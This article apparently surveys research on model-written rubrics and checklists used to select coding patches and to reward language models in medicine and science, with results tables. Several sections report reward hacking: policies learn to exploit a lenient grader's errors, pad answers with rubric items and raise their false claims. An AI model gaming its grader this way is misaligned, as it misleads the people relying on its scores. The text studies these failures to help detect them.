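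An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives an issue description and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It has up to 30 turns to search the files, read code and run commands. The researchers hide the official tests, the human fix and the project's history from it. The agent writes a rubric rather than a fix, giving each criterion a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). GPT-5 then reads the issue, a candidate patch and the rubric and, without running the code, marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

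One issue concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Saving a chart with tightly cropped margins crashed the program if the chart contained a smaller inset chart. The agent wrote 22 criteria of four kinds.

| Kind | Criteria per issue | What it covers | Example from the matplotlib rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | Edits are small, sufficient and in the right place | Leaves the parent class `AnchoredOffsetbox` alone |
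| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks | Works when the user saves with tight margins |
| Integrity | 3–6 | No cheating or needless disruption | Doesn't weaken or skip the existing tests |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The code should behave properly when it runs | Keeps the inset's size and position |

A patch by Qwen3-32B stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero whenever the program couldn't measure it. The patch passed the official tests, but it causes the layout code to ignore the inset, so the saved chart has the inset in the wrong place. The runtime criterion in the table covers this fault.

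Three criteria in the same rubric require, in slightly different words, that the patch set an attribute called `self.figure` before measuring the inset, which is the fix the rubric's author had in mind. A patch that solved the problem by another sound route could lose points three times, although the agent's instructions prohibited counting anything twice.

### Choosing the best of sixteen patches

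Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by best-of-N selection. Two open models each wrote 16 patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each scoring method picked one patch per issue, which counted as solving the issue if it passed the official tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
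| Model judge that reads only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beats the next-best method, the plain model judge, by 3.5 and 4.0 points. It closes 62.5% and 56% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one, compared with 50% and 41% for the plain judge. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither lead would be conclusive alone, but the two together are fairly convincing. Rubrics also cost less than the other methods that use an agent. They cost about $0.29 per issue, including grading all 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests. To explain the results, the researchers say that generated tests must run and separate good patches from bad, while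 comparison with a single reference fix penalises good patches that take a different approach.

To measure how much reading the repository helps, the researchers had Sonnet write rubrics from the issue description alone. For one parser bug, the rubric written with access to the code had required a `visit_Compare` method in a particular class. The rubric written without access required only that the patch address the code that handles relational operators, so the judge had to work out where that code is. The share of issues solved fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B, slightly below the plain judge, and by 1.4 points to 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder, still above the plain judge. The paper calls gathering context "essential", which is too strong for Qwen3-Coder, where the loss was seven issues out of 500.

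Which model wrote the rubric mattered more than which model graded with it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics written by the strongest models led to about 54% of issues being solved, compared with about 43% for rubrics written by Qwen3-32B. Changing the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%.

The researchers also compared rubric scores directly with test results, using ROC-AUC. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the official tests has a higher score than a randomly chosen patch that fails them, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubric scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.886. Most passing patches scored between 0.85 and 1, while the scores of failing patches varied widely and were often around 0.4 to 0.5.

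All these results judge the rubric against the official tests, so they show that it tracks correctness, which is useful for issues that have no tests yet. They aren't evidence about maintainability, because a rubric that matched the test results perfectly would also approve the patches that passed the tests but that METR's maintainers rejected.

### Faults that the tests missed

Only patches that pass the tests but score badly on the rubric can show whether the rubric catches problems the tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for such patches in a sample of 100 issues, counting scores below 0.7 as rejections. They judged 54% of the failed criteria to be useful. The useful criteria most often identified a missed root cause (17.5%) or an important edge case that the patch ignored (15.1%). The other 46% were mostly noise, such as criteria that required one particular fix or repeated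 another criterion. The team's blog post, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), concludes that when rubrics and tests disagree, the rubrics are "often right".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because no person checked the faults. GPT-5 sorted them into useful and useless, using the human fix and the official tests as references. GPT-5 had also made the original judgments that the patches failed those criteria, so it may have confirmed some of its own mistakes, although it used more reasoning the second time. The 54% is a share of criteria, so it doesn't show how many patches had a real fault. Having maintainers review the rejected patches would be a much better check.

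Most of the useful complaints also concern behaviour. A patch that misses the root cause or an edge case will fail for some user, so these are correctness errors that the tests didn't cover. The sorting scheme counts edits in the wrong part of the codebase as useful findings but classes purely stylistic complaints as low utility. The rubric agent is instructed to examine the project's coding style and could well write a criterion about an existing helper, but the study doesn't measure how often it does.

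The original developers' patches averaged 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics, losing points mainly for editing a different place from the one in the rubric. That average is slightly below the range where most of Qwen3-32B's passing patches scored. The comparison is rough, because the developers' patches cover every issue, while the model's passing patches cover only the issues it could solve. Still, it provides no evidence that the rubrics measure whatever makes maintainers prefer human patches.

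### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics only to choose among finished patches. They left training to future work and mentioned reward hacking as one of the difficulties. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) show in *SWE-RM* that how well a reward model selects patches is a poor guide to how well it works in training. They trained reward models to read an agent's whole trajectory (the record of its messages, commands and results) along with the final patch, and to predict whether the patch solved the issue. Two of these models, verifiers A and B, were almost equally good at selection, raising the share of issues solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the researchers used them as rewards, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

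Their explanation is that selection depends only on which output scores highest, while training uses every score. The invented example below has four patches for one issue. The "push" is the patch's score minus the group's average, as in group-relative training.

| Patch | Solves the issue? | Score from A | Push from A | Score from B | Push from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.35 |
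| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Both verifiers select patch 1, but training on B's scores makes the second correct patch less likely and one of the wrong patches slightly more likely. ROC-AUC detects this kind of misordering, and the real verifier A's ROC-AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

Shum and colleagues also blame poor calibration. A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 are correct. They measured calibration error by sorting scores into ten bands and averaging the gap between each band's mean score and its actual success rate. A's error was about a third of B's. In their derivation, the policy update weights each trajectory by its score, so inflated scores for wrong answers bias the update. The size of that bias depends on the calibration error.

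The argument about ordering is sound, but the one about calibration is weaker. A verifier that gave every patch the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from it. Adding 0.2 to every score would ruin calibration but would not affect group-relative training, because the group's average would also rise by 0.2. Calibration errors do harm when they differ between outputs in the same group.

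The two verifiers also learned from different data, though each had 20,000 training examples. A's examples came from several models and sources, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one source and from a model other than the policy, with four failures for every success. B may have misjudged trajectories unlike those it had seen, which is how Gao and colleagues explain overoptimisation. The experiment shows that verifiers that are equally good at selection can differ greatly as rewards, but it does not isolate the cause.

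A better reward model improved the trained policy. A policy trained on test results plus scores from the finished SWE-RM solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. On SWE-bench Live, a policy trained only on SWE-RM's scores solved 20.4% of tasks, while one trained on a poorly calibrated reward model solved 12.0%.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, did train a policy against rubrics written for each issue and repository. Their criteria name the files or functions that should change, the kind of edit expected and a reasonable number of steps. A reward model scores the whole trajectory against the rubric, giving a number s between 0 and 1, and the reward is

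reward = (1 − γ) × s if the patch fails the tests

reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s if it passes

where γ is a constant between ½ and 1. If γ is 0.7, failing patches earn at most 0.3 and passing ones at least 0.7. A tidy patch that doesn't work can therefore never beat one that does, as it can under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula.

Compared with training on tests alone, the rubric raised the share of issues solved from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model and from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens, as expected from a rubric that includes a step budget. The gains are modest, but they show that a repository-specific rubric can work as part of a reward. Han and colleagues measured only test results and efficiency, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code became easier to maintain.

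Some criteria can apply to any repository. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the same four human-written criteria for every task: following a sensible workflow, gathering useful information, planning ahead and avoiding careless errors. A model judge picks the best continuation at intervals as the agent works, and the team trains only on trajectories that also pass the tests. They report higher test accuracy than with filtering by tests alone. Such a list can encourage good working habits in any project, but it can't encourage code that fits a particular codebase.

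### Whether a model can tell that a criterion is met

All these methods rely on a model to apply the criteria correctly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 instances pairs an AI system's output with one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The 843 coding instances use trajectories that average about 49,000 tokens.

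Human labelers marked 698 of the coding criteria as met, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Always answering yes scores 50. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 61.7. Judges did better on research reports, which are much shorter, with a top score of 94.7.

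Two groups of human annotators scored 94.8 and 86.2 on the coding instances, an average of 90.5. The final labels came from resolving disagreements between these same groups, which probably inflated their scores. The best judge was about as reliable as a trained annotator, and newer models may be better.

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes when they follow a pattern, so accuracy alone doesn't show how safe the judge is to train against. Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes accept partial compliance and sometimes add requirements that aren't in the criterion. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding, while Gemini and Claude more often overlooked missing steps. Training against a consistently lenient judge could teach a policy to meet criteria only partly.

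Taking a majority vote over three to five runs of the same judge generally helped, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. The open model GPT-OSS-120B made such mistakes on about a fifth of the coding criteria. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 mark 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, it gave the same answer every time on 98 of them, but such consistency is weak evidence that the answers were right.

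Grading four or five coding criteria in a single call also made every judge tested less accurate, often by 20 points or more. This may also affect Scale AI's method, in which GPT-5 marks the whole rubric, typically about 20 criteria, in one call. But the loss may be slight, because GPT-5 reads only the patch, and batching had small and mixed effects on the grading of RuVerBench's shorter research reports.

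RuVerBench covers only criteria with a definite answer. Before labelling began, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or that nobody could label reproducibly. The remaining criteria include whether an agent read a file before editing it. In a rubric for the stdlib-js function, a RuVerBench score of 89.4 would be some reason to trust a judge's mark on "uses the library's existing helper", but not on "is easy to read".

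## Evaluation criteria that models write for each prompt

A model that writes criteria for a request such as medical advice or a cover letter has only the prompt, perhaps some sample answers, and what it has already learned about good answers, with no repository to read. Researchers have had models write criteria while judging, before training starts, and during training, and have tested how well those criteria match what people value.

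### Principles written while judging

DeepSeek's generalist reward model writes its criteria as part of each judgment (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). It reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes principles for judging answers to that prompt, critiques each answer under those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

Asking a model to write principles may do little to improve its accuracy. On Chat Hard, a set of difficult answer pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct choices, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker open model, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with filtered ones. The filter relied on knowing the right answers, so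 the filtered figures show how much good principles could help, not what a model can do unaided.

The training method, *self-principled critique tuning*, therefore teaches the model to write better principles. In the first stage, the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The researchers discard attempts that favour the wrong answer and prompts the model always gets right, then fine-tune the model on the rest. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 1 when it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. Nobody grades the principles, so training favours any principle that leads to the right verdict, whether or not a person would have chosen it.

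Each attempt produces new principles, so the system can judge the same answers 32 times and add up the scores. A second reward model predicts which attempts are sound and drops the worse half. Averaged over four benchmark scores, the tuned Gemma model reached 69.9% with one attempt, 71.0% with 32, and 72.8% when the filter was added. Without principles, a single attempt scored 67.5%. But on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with people's votes, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the same base model scored 68.3%, compared with 67.2% for the full system.

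### Checklists extracted from instructions

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a model write the criteria before training. Their simpler method is to prompt a model to turn an instruction into yes-or-no questions. Their preferred method is to collect answers of varying quality from four small models, then prompt a larger model to list every way an answer could fail and weight each item from 0 to 100. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the checklists based on sample answers were better overall 56% of the time, and those based on the instruction alone were better 38% of the time.

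According to the checklist for a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, a good answer explains the effects (weight 100), flows logically (90), covers several effects (80), leaves out irrelevant material (75) and is concise (75). A model judge scores the answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the system averages 25 scores per item to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a required keyword appears, the system averages the program's result with the judge's score. The answer's final score is the weighted average over all items.

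The researchers sampled two answers to each of 130,000 real user prompts and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct answer in a suitable tone and gave it the full weight of 100.

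The table compares this training with the same procedure using Skywork, a leading reward model, to choose the better answer in each pair.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (share of requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

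Checklists scored higher than Skywork on the two benchmarks that count satisfied requirements, but Skywork did better on the two that compare whole answers to ordinary requests. Its lead was wide on AlpacaEval, though correcting for length narrows it to 41.5 against 37.1. The results therefore support the paper's title for following stated instructions, but not for general quality.

Skywork was also much more accurate at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench, for example 89.9% to 80.7% on Chat Hard. Training with the less accurate judge still improved instruction following more, another case where agreement on finished outputs poorly predicted usefulness in training.

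### Criteria from comparing current answers

A checklist written in advance can't cover behaviors that the policy develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, the current policy and a control model (either the starting model or the policy from the previous step) each write eight answers to a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the rubric, scores the policy's answers and updates the policy.

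The paper offers a short derivation of why this should help. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. Then

error in the policy update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

where G measures how strongly the probabilities of answers respond to changes in the policy's parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the derivation assumes that quality is a checklist to begin with, and adding a wrong criterion brings no such benefit.

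One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong criterion could get into a rubric. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. The researchers cite a sentence calling this reaction specific to carbon dioxide as a good feature that the rubric misses, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. To write correct criteria by comparing two answers, a model has to know which differences are improvements.

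The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward. The first results column shows win rates on held-out general prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Rubric written by o3-mini | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
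| Rubric written by people | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| People's rubric plus criteria from single answers | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| People's rubric plus criteria from pairs (previous-step control) | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

A rubric that o3-mini wrote from the prompt alone was hardly better than no rubric, while human-written rubrics raised the win rate by another nine points. Models were more useful for extending a human rubric, especially when they could compare answers. But much of the improvement may come from longer answers. The best method gained 25 points over the starting model on AlpacaEval, but only 2.2 after correction for length.

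### Writing criteria and applying them

A poor score can come from bad criteria or from a judge that misapplies good ones. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) separates the two with a framework called GER-Eval. A model first reads a task description and writes criteria, each with a definition and a scale. Models then score outputs using either those criteria or the ones people wrote for the same dataset. The criteria cover a whole task rather than a single prompt, which makes them easier to write.

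The five models wrote sensible criteria for chat. When GPT-4o was given examples, all of its distinct criteria for general assistance matched human ones. Results were less consistent on other tasks. For news summaries, the share of criteria that matched ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the model and prompt. A match is also weak evidence of agreement, since two people can both list "coherence" and mean different things by it.

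Applying the criteria was harder. Even when the models used the human criteria, their agreement with human scores depended heavily on the subject.

| Task | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Open-ended dialogue | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| General assistance | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Biomedical summaries | −0.09 to 0.30 |

Criteria written by one model also worked reasonably well for the others on dialogue. On biomedical summaries, the models' scores for the same criterion barely agreed, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between raters) below 0.2. Adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt left its biomedical scores unchanged 92% of the time, so here too consistency did not indicate accuracy. Better criteria alone would not have fixed this failure, though the models date from around 2024 and newer ones may know more biomedicine.

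### How model-written rubrics differ from physicians'

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tests criteria written for single prompts. It uses HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, each of which has its own rubric written by physicians. Qwen3-14B also wrote rubrics, and the researchers matched each of the model's criteria with the most similar one in the physicians' rubric.

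With no examples to follow, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own had no counterpart in theirs, at a similarity threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls the model's unmatched criteria "hallucinations", though some may be reasonable points that the physicians left out. The researchers then had a judge score physician-written answers using the model's rubrics and the physicians' rubrics. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.43.

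In one conversation, the user is in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' rubric gives 7 points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and deducts 10 for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The model's rubric has criteria for urgent transfer and a list of danger signs, but none for raising her hips or for suggesting manoeuvres she can't perform.

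It also gets the signs wrong. All five of its negative criteria describe good behaviour, such as −5 points for an answer that avoids recommending home treatment. The positive criteria total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so a judge that read them literally would give a perfect answer zero, and failing to do any of the five good things would raise the score. Errors like this may explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'. If so, part of the problem was that the model misunderstood the format, which is largely separate from its medical judgment.

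The remedy is to show the model the rubrics that physicians wrote for 20 similar conversations. This raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.47 for 20 random examples, and reduced the share of missed criteria to 41%. In the labour example, only one of the five negative criteria still had the wrong sign. But the new rubric listed transfer to a better-equipped hospital as a requirement several times, which gives it too much weight.

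Training the model to imitate the physicians' rubrics was less successful. Reinforcement learning with a reward based largely on similarity to those rubrics raised the measured similarity from 0.52 to 0.55 but lowered the correlation between scores from 0.43 to 0.33. Similarity to a good rubric is itself a proxy for usefulness, and in this case it rose while the rubrics became less useful.

### Rubrics that mislead a judge

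A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models write several rubrics for each of 300 hard pairs of answers, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and judges trained from the same two models then chose between the answers.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | High-quality rubric | Low-quality rubric |
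|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A low-quality rubric lowered each judge's performance by about 11 points. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other, so some of the gap between good and bad rubrics comes from the rating method itself. Still, clearly good and clearly bad rubrics changed the judges' choices. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference on average, because most model-written rubrics barely shifted a judge's confidence in either direction.

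Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy is a judge that may reject a rubric. They define the judge's margin as

margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(other answer)

where P is the probability that the judge assigns to choosing that answer. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller. For each pair, the researchers sample 16 rubrics and keep the most helpful and the most misleading. They use these to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before judging. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges again without it.

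The new training made the Qwen judge much more robust to bad rubrics. When the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, an ordinary judge's accuracy dropped from 73% to 52%, while the new judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. In ablations, removing the ability to reject rubrics hurt performance more than removing the better rubric writer. The weaker Tulu judge sometimes rejected good rubrics. It averaged 70.4% across four benchmarks with rubrics written by a larger model, but only 58.3% with the new training.

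"Helpful" here means only that the rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. A rubric could do that by naming a superficial feature that the preferred answer happened to have. This is less likely on pairs where the preferred answer has the less appealing style, but the method doesn't check whether people would endorse the criteria.

### What happens when the model sees the rubric

A model that can recognise good criteria may also be able to meet them when shown them. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, using medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Four untrained base models answered each prompt twice, once without the rubric and once with it. Seeing the rubric raised their scores by 31 to 46 points. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, went from 33 to 78 on the medical prompts.

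One explanation is that the models already had the skill but the prompt didn't bring it out. A model may know that an answer about chest pain should mention when to call an ambulance, but leave it out. The other explanation is that the rubric reveals part of the answer, because many criteria name a fact that the answer should contain. A model can then score highly by restating every item, even if the result is a worse answer for the person who asked.

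The researchers' training method offers some evidence about which explanation is right. The policy writes an answer after seeing only the prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, which also sees the rubric, computes next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward those of the frozen copy, without using a judge. If the rubric mainly reminded the model of general habits, the policy should be able to learn those habits and use them on new prompts.

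The model's scores on new prompts rose by an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, roughly 20% and 11% of the gain from seeing the rubric. Most of that gain may therefore have come from information specific to each prompt, though a better training method might transfer more of it. On average, the improvements on new prompts were about the same as those from reinforcement learning with a model judge.

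A check of factual claims in one model's medical answers suggests that covering more items leads to more false claims. Before training, answers averaged 15.8 claims, of which a model checker found 30.5% false or made up. After self-distillation, they averaged 25.8 claims, with 35.1% false, so the average answer went from about five false claims to nine. After training with a judge, they averaged 38.4 claims, with 45.1% false. The checker can make mistakes, but the rise in false claims fits the second explanation better than the first. A better test would be to have experts who hadn't seen the rubric compare answers written with and without it.

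### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompt one language model to act in turn as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. The attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and the quality judge confirms the defect. The repairer then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and the reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

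In one example, the rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, an answer that explains convergence wrongly passes because the criterion about its definition is loosely worded.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Writing out full bad answers without trying to beat the rubric lowered accuracy to 72.8%, and trying to beat the rubric without writing out full answers lowered it to 71.7%, so both parts seem to matter. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

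Accuracy rose most on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, by 12 to 13 points compared with rubrics written directly. It rose by about 4 points on both sets of chat questions and about 3 on both sets of coding questions. The method requires each criterion to state the facts or values needed to apply it, so repairing a mathematics rubric may largely mean solving the problem and writing down the solution. That doesn't help much in judging whether a cover letter is dull. The attacker can also expose only defects that the quality judge recognises, so it can't expose faults of taste that the underlying model misses.

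### Agreement with people who disagree

Even good criteria may fail to raise agreement with people. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested six ways of generating checklists with eight model judges. They tried using a checklist only when a judge gave inconsistent verdicts on repeated runs. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of checklist method and judge when judges chose between two answers, but in none when they scored single answers from 1 to 5.

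The researchers then looked for individual items that had lowered agreement with the human scores. They found that more than 85% of these items were usable, and that 77% of the usable ones overlapped with criteria people had written for the same tasks. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scores were inconsistent, and the three expert raters' scores did correlate at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones. But the raters may also have agreed that an item was valid and given it little weight in their overall score. In that case the problem would be how the items are added up, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

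Model-written criteria can clearly improve a judge's agreement with human labels, particularly when the model sees sample answers or expert rubrics before writing them. Many of those labels depend on whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, so they are a weaker test of taste. Most of the tests also used existing answers that had not been optimized to score well on the rubric. Long training against medical and science checklists can damage answers in ways that such tests don't detect.

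## Medical and science answers trained against checklists

Several teams have trained language models for hundreds of steps against rubrics for medical and science questions, then checked the answers with judges or criteria not used in training. These experiments test whether rubric scores still track quality after a model has learned to score well on them, and the earliest results were encouraging.

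### Gains over a single score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, started with about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, all with reference answers. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each prompt and its reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded the pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earned points for avoiding them.

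They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. *Explicit aggregation* is the usual weighted sum of separately judged criteria. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, so the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Implicit aggregation did best. Its relative gains over training on a 1-to-10 score from a judge without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

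In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

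Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by people when the model had a good reference answer to work from, and worse when it didn't. According to the paper, even rubrics written without a reference answer, the weakest rubric method, significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but a lead of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that claim.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main HealthBench comparison. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its HealthBench score would have risen too. Exploiting the judge can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but that gain was much smaller.

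### When the grader accepts too much

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose team includes three of the same researchers, tested how much the choice of grader matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. During training, each policy's answers were marked against the rubrics by either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On medical answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1%.

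Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Under the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent new gains satisfied GPT-4o-mini but not the criterion. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, showed the same rise of about 25 points.

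The rate could rise somewhat even if the policy were not exploiting anything. Once a policy stops improving, the grader will still credit some criteria that it did not credit at the previous check, and more of those new credits will be ordinary grading mistakes.

HealthBench provides firmer evidence, because its prompts and rubrics came from a different source and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. When the policy was trained against the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. When it was trained against the strong grader, its score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training against GPT-4o-mini therefore improved the answers at first, and continuing it made them worse. The early improvement suggests that the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* were at least partly real.

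To find out what the weak grader was getting wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 rejected credits from all four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error occurred about equally often. One medical criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers in this table show how a grader could wrongly credit that criterion.

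| Error | Share of cases | What the answer contains | Why the grader accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Plasma rises more than red cells | It overlooks the missing point about dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Blood tests in pregnancy often show low haemoglobin | It infers the explanation itself |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Blood volume rises in pregnancy | The claim is on the right topic |

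The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. All three kinds favour answers that mention many things briefly. The strong grader made fewer errors of each kind but did not eliminate any of them.

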